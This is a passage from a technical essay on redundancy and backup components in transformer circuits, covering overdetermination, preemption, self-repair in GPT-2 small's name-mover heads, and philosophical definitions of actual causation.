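The obvious remedy is to patch several components at once. Let $Y(C)$ be the output on the clean input when every component in the set $C$ has its corrupted activation, so that $Y(\varnothing)$ is the normal output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that

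$$Y(\varnothing) - Y(C) = \sum_{M \in C} \text{noising effect}(M) + \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(T).$$

The last term adds up a cross-interaction for every pair, triple and larger group within $C$. For a pair it is

$$\text{xINT}(A, B) = Y(\{A\}) + Y(\{B\}) - Y(\varnothing) - Y(\{A, B\}),$$

which is how much A's noising effect grows once B is also corrupted. For OR this is 1 + 1 − 1 − 0 = +1. The sign is opposite to that of the single-component interaction in the table, which is easy to trip over when comparing results.

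Testing pairs isn't always enough. If three components are each sufficient, corrupting any one or two of them leaves the output at 1. The single effects and the interactions between pairs are therefore all zero, and the entire effect is in the term for the triple. With ten interchangeable components, the output wouldn't change until a researcher had corrupted all ten.

The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets in total. Testing each subset takes a separate run for every prompt. Even the 26 heads in the published circuit have 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by ablating groups they already suspected of doing the same job, but this works only when a researcher has some idea of which components belong together.

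Large groups also interact in ways that you can't predict from their members' scores. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small, which lowered the logit difference by 4.75. Corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the other 118 heads lowered the difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but *raised* it by 1.08 when the circuit was already corrupted. So these heads help the model when the circuit is working but push it toward the wrong name when it isn't. The usual test of a circuit ablates everything outside it and checks whether the behavior survives, so it measures the other heads' contribution only while the circuit is working.

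### Benchmarks with little redundancy to find

Researchers often test methods for finding circuits on models whose circuits they already know. Some of these models come from Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for these methods. In 99 of them, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

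This happens because the compiler keeps the program's variables apart, giving each one a set of directions in the residual stream that is perpendicular to all the others, and an operation reads only from the directions it needs. Patching a component can therefore interact with the rest of the model only if an operation combines that component's output with something else that changed, for example by comparing two counts.

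An OR gate whose inputs both change between the prompts has an interaction of −1, so the 99 programs contain no such gate as measured on those inputs. A method that uses only noising could get a perfect score on these programs and still miss every redundant component in a trained language model. Good results on these benchmarks are evidence that a method can find components with additive effects. The 30 remaining programs would be a better test, and Mueller recommends going further by building small models that deliberately include overdetermination and preemption.

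### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, try to find redundant causes without searching every combination. They divide edges, the connections through which one component's output reaches another, into three types. In an AND gate, every edge is necessary for the receiving component to have its effect. In an OR gate, any one edge is enough. In what they call an ADDER gate, each edge contributes separately to a sum.

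They illustrate the gates with two attention heads that each output 1, or 0 when ablated. If $s$ is the sum of the two outputs, $\max(0, s - 1)$ behaves as an AND gate and $1 - \max(0, 1 - s)$ as an OR gate. For the ADDER gate, they raise one head's output to 1.5 and use $\max(0, s)$.

Three common kinds of circuit search, all based on noising, treat the OR gate differently. A greedy search removes one edge and leaves it out because the output doesn't change. Removing the other edge then makes the output fall, so the search keeps that one. The search order alone determines which edge ends up in the circuit. A method that learns which edges to keep also finds just one, because it is penalized for every extra edge. A method that estimates effects from the gradient finds neither, since the output is flat when both heads are on. With denoising, restoring either edge alone restores the output,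 so both edges can be found.

| Gate | Edges that noising finds | Edges that denoising finds |
|---|---|---|
| AND | all | one or none |
| OR | one or none | all |
| ADDER | all | all |

The proposed method therefore runs both searches. It labels edges found only by noising as AND, edges found only by denoising as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER. Running both searches takes roughly twice the compute of running one, but this is still a tiny fraction of the compute needed to test all subsets.

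Chen and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 small with three tasks, including indirect object identification. Removing a circuit found by the combined method damaged the model's performance more than removing a noising circuit with the same number of edges. The combined circuits were also more stable across random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 edges on the name task, two runs of the greedy noising search differed by about 22 more edges than two runs of the combined version. The corresponding gap was about 90 edges for the method that learns which edges to keep, and only about 5 for the gradient method. We should expect this pattern if much of the instability comes from an arbitrary choice between redundant edges, because the gradient method finds no OR edges, so this choice doesn't arise.

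When Chen and colleagues kept only the circuit and ablated the rest, the combined circuits generally did no better than the noising ones. They accept that this makes it hard to show their circuits are superior, but their theory predicts the result. One edge of an OR gate is enough to reproduce the behavior, so a test of sufficiency cannot detect that the others are missing. The exception was the gradient method, which finds no OR edges and did clearly worse with noising alone.

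Chen and colleagues' experiments do not clearly show that an "OR edge" in GPT-2 is one of several causes that are each enough. They removed one or two edges leading to the same component and found that removing a single OR edge had little effect on the output. That result nearly follows from the definition, since they count an edge as OR only if they did not find it by noising. Removing whole combined circuits does more damage, which is better evidence, but those circuits contain many gates of all three types.

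The labels also depend on the sizes of the two circuits. If the denoising circuit is much larger than the noising one, ADDER edges are misclassified as OR. Chen and colleagues therefore give both circuits the same number of edges, assuming that the circuits align best when they are equal in size.

Gates in sequence cause a further problem. Their analysis assumes that the receiving component connects directly to the output. Suppose instead that

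$$Y = \min(\max(A_1, A_2), A_3),$$

where all three inputs are 1 when clean and 0 when corrupted. Corrupting $A_1$ does nothing because $A_2$ is still on. Restoring $A_1$ in the corrupted run also does nothing, because $A_3$ is off. The same goes for $A_2$, so neither noising nor denoising detects these two inputs if we patch one component at a time. A greedy noising search would find one of them. To find both, we have to corrupt them together or restore one of them along with $A_3$. Transformers have many layers in which an OR gate can feed into an AND gate, so running both tests improves the odds of finding a redundant component but doesn't guarantee it.

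### How necessary are discovered circuits?

If redundancy is common, removing a discovered circuit might do little harm, because components outside it would be enough. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured this on six tasks in language models of 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the top-scoring 10% of components, and they defined the task's circuit as everything selected for at least half of the prompts. They then set the circuit's activations to zero. Since removing any large set of components does some damage, they compared the result with removing a random set of the same size and composition:

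$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random set} - \text{accuracy without circuit}}{\text{accuracy of intact model}}.$$

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs were clearly necessary in this sense for five of the tasks, but not for a Boolean logic task. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were also often necessary, but removing the one for indirect object identification left accuracy unchanged.

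Overdetermination is one possible explanation for the exception, but there are others. The circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task in GPT-2 small consists of attention heads, so the neurons may matter less. The selected neurons also varied a great deal from prompt to prompt. Across models and tasks, the shared neuron circuit covered only about 4% of the neurons selected for a typical prompt, compared with 78% to 89% for circuits of heads and MLPs. Removing the shared neurons therefore leaves most of the selected neurons in place. Showing redundancy would require finding a second set of neurons such that removing both sets lowers accuracy but removing either one alone does not.

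A high necessity score is also ambiguous, because the model may need a component for many tasks rather than for one in particular. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLPs lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits did under one scoring method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. For circuits of neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. Li and Subramani explain the smaller gaps for heads and MLPs by noting that most of these components in one task's circuit also belong to the other tasks' circuits. The model depends on these shared components much as it depends on having an input layer, so knowing that they are necessary does little to explain how it does a particular task.

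### Do redundant causes go missing?

Mueller argued in 2024 that interpretability research systematically misses redundant causes. Other researchers had already shown that trained networks contain a lot of redundancy, for instance by deleting many of a model's weights without much loss in performance. A search that tests one component at a time will tend to miss components whose function is duplicated elsewhere in the network.

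Mueller's example has two neurons that feed a third whose response levels off. We can put numbers on it by letting the third neuron's activation be

$$B = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - 8(A_1 + A_2)}}.$$

With both inputs at 1, B is almost exactly 1. With only one at 1, B is 0.98, and with neither, it is 0.02. Removing one input lowers B by less than 0.02, but removing both lowers it by 0.98. A search that removes one neuron at a time and ignores effects below 0.05 would therefore miss both neurons.

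The natural reply is that components in a neural network usually each add to a result, rather than each being enough to produce it. Suppose two heads each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1. With both heads the difference is 3, with one it is 1, and with neither it is −1. Ablating either head lowers the difference by 2, so a researcher who measures logits will find both. Mueller grants that such effects are often additive and that each component can then be found.

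This reply applies Bunzl's argument to neural networks. It takes both heads to produce the exact logit difference, but either head alone is enough to give "Mary" a higher logit than "John", so the heads overdetermine that coarser outcome. The interaction is zero if we measure the logit difference and −1 if we record only which name has the higher logit. Whether a network contains overdetermination therefore depends partly on which effect we want to explain.

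Additivity is a good defense for a researcher who measures logits and reports the size of every effect. It helps less when the researcher lists only the components above a cutoff, which, as Mueller notes, is how many circuits are identified. Nor are contributions always additive in logits. L9H9's two scores, 2.58 and 0.29, are both logit differences, and adding up independent contributions cannot produce that gap. However, Chen and colleagues found that ADDER gates had by far the largest effect on the output in GPT-2 small. The evidence fits a network that mostly adds contributions but has enough redundancy for a search based on noising alone to give misleading results.

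Mueller thinks that missing even a few components would matter, because the omissions would not be random. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, a search will keep missing the more redundant kinds. Using more varied prompts can help. For example, one neuron might respond to geographical terms and another to political terms, with both raising the probability of a country's name. On prompts that contain both kinds of terms, each neuron may look unnecessary, but a prompt with only geographical terms would reveal the first.

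Mueller also conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Researchers had found backup components that take over after an ablation, which is preemption. The OR gates of Chen and colleagues are closer to simultaneous overdetermination. In the name task, these gates nearly always join edges from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one later head.

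But when Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched induction heads one at a time, they found clear noising effects and almost no pure indirect effect, which is the AND pattern. The two results may be compatible. An induction head sends its output to many later components, so it can be redundant for one of them and still matter for the answer. Chen and colleagues also tested single edges after their search had replaced others. But an OR gate at one component does not show that two heads are each enough for "Mary". In 2026, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, including Mueller, wrote only that overdetermination and preemption seem likely to be frequent.

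A direct demonstration would use a single prompt and two components that are both active on it. Removing either component alone would have to leave the answer unchanged, removing both would have to change it, and restoring either one in the corrupted run would have to bring it back. The researcher would also need to check that each component does the same thing whether or not the other is there, since a component that becomes more active only when the other is ablated is a backup.

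## Backup components that take over

A backup component does little in the intact model but takes over when another component fails, so ablating the component that produced an answer may leave the answer unchanged.

### Early and late preemption

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of preemption according to what stops the backup. In early preemption, the cause stops the backup before the effect occurs. Assassin B holds back as soon as A fires, while the dictator is still alive. In late preemption, the backup is still under way when the effect occurs, and only the effect stops it. Billy's stone is still in the air when the bottle breaks, so it has nothing to hit.

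Lewis's chains of dependence work for early preemption, where the backup stops some time before the effect, but not for late preemption. In 2000, as Mueller recounts, Lewis extended the theory from whether an event occurs to how and when it occurs. To test a candidate cause, we vary it a little and check whether the effect varies too. If Suzy's stone had been heavier or had arrived earlier, the bottle would have broken differently. Similar changes to Billy's stone would have made no difference, as long as it still arrived second. But Billy could also have thrown early enough for his stone to arrive first, so his throw has some influence on the breaking too, and Lewis could say only that Suzy's has much more.

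A transformer computes its final logits after every layer has run, so the final answer cannot stop a backup component from acting. If that answer is the effect we want to explain, backups in a network are cases of early preemption, which Lewis's chains of causal dependence should be able to handle.

Interpretability researchers already measure the relevant link in the causal chain. Suppose that head A in layer 9 adds a vector to the residual stream that favors "Mary", and that head B in layer 10 would add a similar vector if A's were missing. If we remove A's vector before layer 10, B replaces it. But if we remove it after B has run, it is too late for B to replace it, and the logit of "Mary" falls. A's vector after layer 10 is like the assassin's bullet in mid-air. The size of this drop, with everything else held fixed, is A's direct effect. Researchers usually calculate it without a second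 run, by multiplying the head's output by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits.

### How a backup hides the real cause

One might expect that ablating components one at a time would find the component that did the work and miss only its backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, construct a model with a perfect one. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary component is intact and 0 when we ablate it, and let $b$ be the same for the backup. The strength of the signal for the right answer is

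$$\text{signal} = q + (1 - q)\,b.$$

The signal stays at 1 if we ablate either component alone and falls to 0 only if we ablate both. Gong and colleagues compare this backup with a component that doesn't appear in the formula. In the intact model, the two can have the same activation, the same derivative and the same ablation effect of zero, so no score based on these three quantities can distinguish them. But the primary component's ablation effect is also zero, so a search by single ablations would miss the real cause along with the backup.

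Lewis's later account does not help with this model. When $b = 1$, the signal is $q + 1 - q = 1$ for every value of $q$, so making the primary weaker or stronger has no influence on the output.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, give another toy model, in which gradual changes do reveal the cause. The primary's output $x$ normally equals the input $u$, and the final output is

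$$y = x + f, \qquad f = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x = u \\ u & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ at $u$, so zero ablation shows no effect. Setting $x$ to $u/2$ gives $y = 1.5u$, which shows that $x$ affects $y$. Whether gradual changes reveal a hidden cause therefore depends on how the backup responds to them.

Real models usually repair only part of the damage from an ablation. If a component's direct effect is $d$ and the rest of the model restores a fraction $r$ of it, then ablation shows an effect of $(1 - r)d$. At $r = 0.7$, a head that adds 2 to the logit of "Mary" appears to add only 0.6. If $r$ is greater than 1, the head appears to lower the logit. A search that ablates one component at a time finds the primary component only if the effect left after repair exceeds the researcher's cutoff.

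### The name movers in GPT-2 small

The circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 small ends with heads that attend from the last position of the prompt to a name and copy it to the output. Wang and colleagues called these heads name movers. The three primary name movers, L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0, copy the correct name, such as "Mary". Two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, push toward the wrong name.

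Wang and colleagues also listed eight backup name movers, which they found by ablating the three primary name movers and measuring the direct effects of the remaining heads. Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that the list consists of the eight heads outside the circuit's other groups whose effect then exceeded 2%, a threshold that Wang and colleagues themselves called arbitrary. Only four of the eight resemble name movers. Of the other four, two attend equally to both names and two attend mainly to an occurrence of the repeated name.

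Gong and colleagues repeated the ablation, replacing the primary heads' outputs with zeros. The table shows how much each group of heads contributed directly to the logit difference between the two names before and after the ablation.

| Heads | Intact model | Primaries ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 primary name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 documented backups | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
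| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The rows for the heads do not quite add up to the last row because MLPs and the token itself also contribute.) The primary heads accounted for nearly all of the logit difference in the intact model, but removing them lowered it by only 11%.

The documented backups supplied a little less than half of the repair. The other 133 heads, which include the two negative name movers, changed by slightly more in total. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched the three primaries, the noising effect of L10H7 went from −1.25 to +0.27, so this head no longer pushed the output toward the wrong name. Much of the change among the 133 heads may therefore come from negative heads that no longer have a copied name to suppress. This kind of repair doesn't require a backup head to take over the copying.

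The primaries also look unimportant when ablated one at a time. Gong and colleagues found that the three single ablations lowered the logit difference by a total of 0.30, about an eighth of the primaries' direct contribution. Scaling the primaries down in four equal steps reduced the logit difference smoothly, but only from 2.58 to 2.36, while the backups' average effect increased at every step. In this respect GPT-2 is more like the model with the perfect backup than the toy model of McGrath and colleagues.

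Patching gives similar results. The table shows what Vaidyanathan and colleagues found for the three primary heads by denoising, which measures the pure indirect effect, and by noising. The last column ranks the noising effects of all 144 heads from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Pure indirect effect | Noising effect | Rank by noising effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | 12 |
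| L9H6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | 142 |
| L10H0 | 0.821 | 0.378 | 10 |

These are the top three heads in the model by pure indirect effect. But L9H6 is the third most harmful head by noising effect, because corrupting it *raises* the logit difference by almost half a logit. The rest of the model more than compensates for the loss. So in the best-studied circuit in a language model, testing heads one at a time can misclassify a primary cause as well as its backups.

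### Removing the primaries first

Since a backup's effect appears only when the primary is gone, one can look for backups by ablating every other component twice, once with the primaries in place and once without them. Gong and colleagues call this conditional co-ablation. Let $z$ be the intact model's logits, and let subscripts show what we have ablated, so that $z_S$ are the logits without the set of primaries $S$. The effect of ablating a candidate $u$ is

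$$\delta_u = z - z_u \quad \text{with the primaries,} \qquad \delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S,u} \quad \text{without them.}$$

Each effect is a list with one change for every token in the vocabulary. To turn it into a single number, they take the variance of the changes, weighting each token by its probability $p_i$ in the intact model, and average over prompts:

$$E(\delta) = \text{mean over prompts of } \sum_i p_i\,(\delta_i - \bar\delta)^2.$$

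Here $\bar\delta$ is the weighted mean change, which is subtracted because adding the same amount to every logit does not change the probabilities. The candidate's score is the increase in its effect, $E(\delta_{u|S}) - E(\delta_u)$. In the model with the perfect backup, the backup has a positive score and the irrelevant component has a score of zero.

In GPT-2 small there are 141 candidates, so the method takes 283 runs per prompt in addition to the normal one. Testing combinations would take far more runs, but this method requires the researcher to know the primaries already. If the backups compensate so well that single ablations don't reveal the primaries, the researcher has to identify them another way, such as by their direct effects.

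Gong and colleagues checked the ranking against the eight documented backups. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup scores higher than a randomly chosen other head. Guessing would give 0.5. Conditional co-ablation reached 0.941, while the best method that used only effects in the intact model reached 0.665. Because the other heads greatly outnumber the backups, some can still rank near the top even when the AUC is high. Four of the top eight heads were documented backups, as were about six of the top twenty.

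The improvement comes mainly from comparing each head's effect before and after removing the primaries. Measuring effects only after removal gave an AUC of 0.758, because heads that were always important also rank high. A gradient-based method that was otherwise quite different reached 0.938 when it also took the difference between the two states. The choice of heads to remove also matters. When the researchers instead removed sets of three other heads, matched for depth and for the damage their removal caused, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

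This check is somewhat circular, since Wang and colleagues also identified the backups by ablating the primaries. Gong and colleagues therefore made a second list without ablating the primaries. They looked for heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little in the intact model, and found five. Conditional co-ablation recovered these with an AUC of 0.983, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

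The second list also shows that backups can be detected in the intact model by measuring something other than their effects. The documented backups attend to the correct name 5.8 times as strongly as other heads do on average, and ranking heads by this attention alone gives an AUC of 0.96. One of them, L10H6, attends to the name both before and after the primaries are removed, though its contribution to the logit difference is only 0.07 before and 0.21 after. The proof about perfect backups is correct, but GPT-2's backups are easier to detect than perfect ones for a researcher who knows what a name mover looks like.

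Evidence from other circuits is weaker. In twelve tests covering four kinds of heads in GPT-2, the score had an average rank correlation of only 0.123 with how much repair each head did. Gong and colleagues also ablated four induction heads in each of eight other models, along with ten more heads chosen by the method being tested. The ten chosen by conditional co-ablation did more damage than random ones in all eight models, averaging 6.70 times as much across model families. However, the average was 6.86 for a gradient method that used only the intact model. Conditional co-ablation's large advantage on name movers may be specific to a circuit whose backups have unusually little effect in the intact model.

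### Freezing the backups

A head can become more active after an ablation without helping to repair the output. To test for repair, Gong and colleagues ablated the primaries and then froze a group of heads, forcing them to give the same outputs as in the intact model so that they could not respond to the loss of the primaries.

Freezing the eight documented backups lowered the logit difference by 0.57. Freezing the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores lowered it by 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads. The response of these heads therefore accounts for part of the repair.

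On average, the model still favored the correct name with any of these groups frozen. Without the primaries, the average logit difference was 2.29, so it was about 1.72 with the documented backups frozen and about 1.39 with the top-scoring heads frozen. The most damaging group of eight, chosen because their activity tends to rise and fall with that of the primaries, lowered the difference by 1.97, leaving 0.32.

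If none of the later components had responded, the difference would have been roughly 0.05 (the original 2.57 minus the primaries' direct contribution of 2.52), and the two names would have been nearly tied on average. Freezing any one of these groups does not change the outcome because heads outside the group also compensate.

These are averages, so the wrong name can still score higher on individual prompts. When Gong and colleagues ablated all three primaries and all eight backups, the average difference was still 1.27, but accuracy fell to 71.4%.

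The choice of effect matters again here. With the eight backup heads frozen, the *size* of the logit difference clearly depends on the primaries, but whether "Mary" gets a higher logit than "John" usually does not. Some definitions of causation hold a backup fixed in this way to reveal the real cause. To reveal the primaries as a cause of "Mary" getting the higher logit, a researcher would have to hold much more of the network fixed than the documented backups.

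### Which of the eight are backups?

Noising a preempted backup should have a larger effect when the primaries are missing, whereas noising a head that works alongside the primaries should have about the same effect either way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the effect of noising each documented backup with the primaries present and with them missing.

| Head | Effect with primaries intact | Effect with primaries corrupted | Role |
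|---|---|---|---|
| L10H2 | 0.05 | 0.31 | backup |
| L11H9 | 0.05 | 0.11 | weak backup |
| L10H6 | 0.18 | 0.27 | contributor and backup |
| L11H2 | −0.36 | 0.24 | harmful, then helpful |
| L10H10 | 0.11 | 0.10 | parallel contributor |
| L10H1 | 0.11 | 0.13 | parallel contributor |
| L9H7 | 0.34 | 0.36 | parallel contributor |
| L9H0 | −0.02 | −0.02 | almost no effect |

L10H2 is the clearest case of preemption, since it does almost nothing until the primaries fail. L10H6 already helps in the intact model and helps more afterwards, so it doesn't fit neatly into either category. The stories about assassins and stones include no partly active backup like this. L11H2 is even stranger, because it pushes toward the wrong name until the primaries are gone.

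Vaidyanathan and colleagues identify L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 as heads that behave like name movers but do not respond to the loss of the primaries. The change for L9H7 is also very small. The architecture explains this for the two heads in layer 9, because heads in the same layer work in parallel and no head can read from a later layer. Since the primaries are in layers 9 and 10, ablating them cannot alter the output of L9H0 or L9H7, but it can change the later effects of that output. These two heads could still be on the list because Wang and colleagues selected heads by the size of their effect after the ablation, whether or not that effect had grown.

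A researcher could not have sorted the heads this way from their individual interaction values. L10H10 is not redundant with the name movers, although its interaction of −0.37 suggests redundancy. L10H2 is the clearest backup, but its interaction is only −0.07. Each value combines a head's relations to everything else that changes between the two prompts, so it cannot show which component the head would replace.

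The two groups used different interventions, which may affect the classification. Gong and colleagues set the primaries to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues gave them activations from a prompt with other names. Gong and colleagues also measured direct contributions, while a noising effect includes the resulting changes in later heads. If L10H10 contributes more after the primaries fail but later heads compensate more strongly for losing it, its noising effect might not change. The results agree for L10H6, the only head for which both groups report individual figures.

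Like attention heads, MLPs can have overlapping functions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing a date range with a later year. Ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is more than the sum of the separate drops. Each MLP therefore matters more when the other is missing, but this test does not show whether one takes over only when the other is ablated or both are active all along.

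### Self-repair in other models

Wang and colleagues suggested that backups might result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup components. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found the same behavior in a 7-billion-parameter language model that Google DeepMind had trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads when one is cut off.

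"The Hydra Effect" (McGrath et al., 2023) used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport a given athlete plays. It replaced the output of one whole layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts, then compared the direct effects of all later layers before and after the replacement. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute much more to the correct answer. Later MLPs lowered the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, but lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the token was ablated. Together, these two responses restored about 70% of the drop in the logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

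Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in individual heads and on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is 0.3. In several model families, many heads in the later layers showed repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated, so that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit.

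Part of this repair involves no backup. Before a transformer computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number $\sigma$ that is proportional to the stream's length as a vector. Removing a head that points in the same direction as the rest of the stream makes the stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number $\sigma'$ and everything that remains gets larger. With $\Delta_{\text{head}}$ as the change in the head's direct effect, and no other components responding, the logit changes by

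$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta_{\text{head}}.$$

Suppose the logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5 and $\sigma/\sigma' = 1.02$. The logit then changes by $0.30 - 0.51 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that rescaling repairs about 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. Zero ablation tends to change the scale most, so researchers who use it will see more of this kind of repair.

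In a second mechanism, called anti-erasure, neurons partly cancel what earlier components add. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, then removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons can account for much of this effect. For one head in Llama-7B, the most responsive neuron in the last layer repaired at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases.

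Neither of these mechanisms is preemption, because the ablated head does not keep another component from producing the answer. In the anti-erasure example, the head's net contribution is 0.3, and ablation measures it correctly. Rescaling is largely a side effect of the intervention. A large amount of measured self-repair is therefore not evidence of an equally large number of backups. In the name-mover circuit, however, rescaling explains only part of the backups' response. When Gong and colleagues held the scale fixed, the documented backups kept 81% of the growth in their effects.

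It is still unclear why models have backups for failures that never happen in normal use. Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads may be able to do the same job, and that the first to do it leaves a sign in the residual stream that the job is done. If we ablate that head, the sign is missing and a later head does the job instead. In support of this, they found that the backup name movers begin to copy names when given the residual stream that the primaries normally read. But they note that induction heads do not seem to have backups, so the idea cannot cover every kind of head.

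Backups may also be absent for some tasks. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studied whether models expect a person or a thing to come next. "The bridge was inspected by the" calls for a person, such as an engineer, and "The bridge was flooded by the" for something like a storm. In GPT-2 small and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters, the paper found circuits that restored at least 85% of the difference between two such prompts. Ablating only the 20 most important connections left less than 10% of that difference.

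Punzo and colleagues then deleted each circuit and searched again in what was left. In every model, the best new circuit restored less than 0.05% of the difference. When they deleted only the top 20 connections, the best new circuits restored between 1.6% and 5.6%. They conclude there is no strong, compact backup circuit, but they do not rule out redundancy spread over many connections.

This is good evidence that nothing takes over when the whole circuit is missing, but weaker evidence about individual components within the circuit. One of the most important connections was from the input to the first MLP, where information about the verb enters the circuit. Deleting it may also keep that information from reaching any later backup. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers by removing three heads near the end of the circuit and leaving everything before them in place. A search for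 backups in the animacy circuit would likewise have to remove only a few late components, so that the information about the verb still reaches the rest.

### When an explanation can leave out a backup

McGrath and colleagues ask which component is responsible for an output, the layer that has the effect in the intact network or the circuits that compensate after an ablation. If the intact network produced the output, the layer must be responsible. A head that stayed dormant on a prompt did not help produce the answer, just as assassin B did not help kill the dictator, so an explanation of that answer can omit the head without missing a cause.

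Leaving the backup out of the explanation is a mistake if the question is what the model would do without the primary components. Removing the three name movers lowers the logit difference to 2.29, but someone who knew only the direct contributions in the intact model would predict about 0.05. The same mistake could mislead a developer who wants to remove a behavior. Ablating the components that produce the behavior may barely change it, and even if it disappears on the prompts the developer tried, a backup may restore it on others.

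The usual standards for circuits combine these two questions. Wang and colleagues require a circuit to be complete, meaning that ablating part of it should have the same effect on the circuit alone as on the full model. Gong and colleagues measured the difference between these two effects when the primaries were removed. It was 0.47 for a circuit without the backups and 0.24 after they added the eight heads with the highest conditional co-ablation scores. By this standard, a circuit without the backups is worse, even if it contains everything that produced the answer. Gong and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation of a self-repairing model must describe how responsibility shifts when a circuit fails. That requirement is reasonable for explaining how the model is *able* to do the task, but too strict for explaining one answer.

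The distinction is less clear in GPT-2 than in the stories, because most of its backups are not fully dormant. Together, the eight documented backups contribute 0.57 to the logit difference in the intact model. Heads such as L10H10 and L10H1 belong in an explanation of the answer because they help produce it, whatever they would do if the primaries failed. L10H2 has an effect of 0.05, so an explanation could omit it with little loss.

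A head may also be a backup only for certain prompts. Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers sometimes copy names on ordinary text without any ablation. The label "backup" describes what these heads do on one narrow set of sentences, and a researcher who started from different text might have classified some of them as primary heads.

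## Definitions of causation that allow for backups

We could learn what a component with a backup was contributing by removing it while keeping the backup from responding. Halpern's 2015 version of his and Pearl's definition of an actual cause turns this idea into a general test.

### The definition

Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines causes relative to a set of structural equations and the inputs that actually occurred. Let C be a variable or a set of variables, and let E be the effect. C's actual value caused E if three conditions hold:

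1. C had that value, and E happened.
2. There is another value $c'$ for C, and a set W of other variables, such that E would not have happened if C had been $c'$ and every variable in W had kept its actual value.
3. No smaller part of C meets the first two conditions.

With $w$ for the actual values of W, and E = 1 when the effect happens, the second condition is

$$E(C \leftarrow c',\; W \leftarrow w) = 0.$$

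Variables outside C and W follow their equations as usual. W can be empty, which reduces the condition to the ordinary dependence test, so any single variable that the effect depends on still counts as a cause. The minimality condition excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a cigarette caused a fire, dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

The 2005 version also lets us set the variables in W to values they did not have. This makes it much more permissive, so it needs a further condition to exclude false causes. Halpern dropped such settings because, when we argue that Suzy broke the bottle, we point to what actually happened: her stone hit it and Billy's did not.

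### The two stones

Let ST and BT be 1 if Suzy and Billy throw, SH and BH be 1 if their stones hit the intact bottle, and BS be 1 if the bottle shatters. Suzy's stone arrives first, so

$$SH = ST, \qquad BH = \min(BT,\, 1 - SH), \qquad BS = \max(SH, BH).$$

| Change | Held at its actual value | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Suzy doesn't throw | nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 |
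| Suzy doesn't throw | BH = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Billy doesn't throw | nothing | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Billy doesn't throw | BH = 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If Suzy doesn't throw and we hold BH at 0, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. If Billy doesn't throw, the bottle still breaks whichever actual facts we hold fixed, because Suzy still throws and her stone still hits. The two throws together satisfy the second condition, but they aren't a minimal set because Suzy's throw satisfies it alone, so Billy's throw isn't even part of a cause.

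The definition also works for a hiker who ducks to avoid a boulder. Without the boulder, the hiker would survive whether or not we hold the ducking fixed, so the boulder did not cause the survival.

### Freezing a backup in a network

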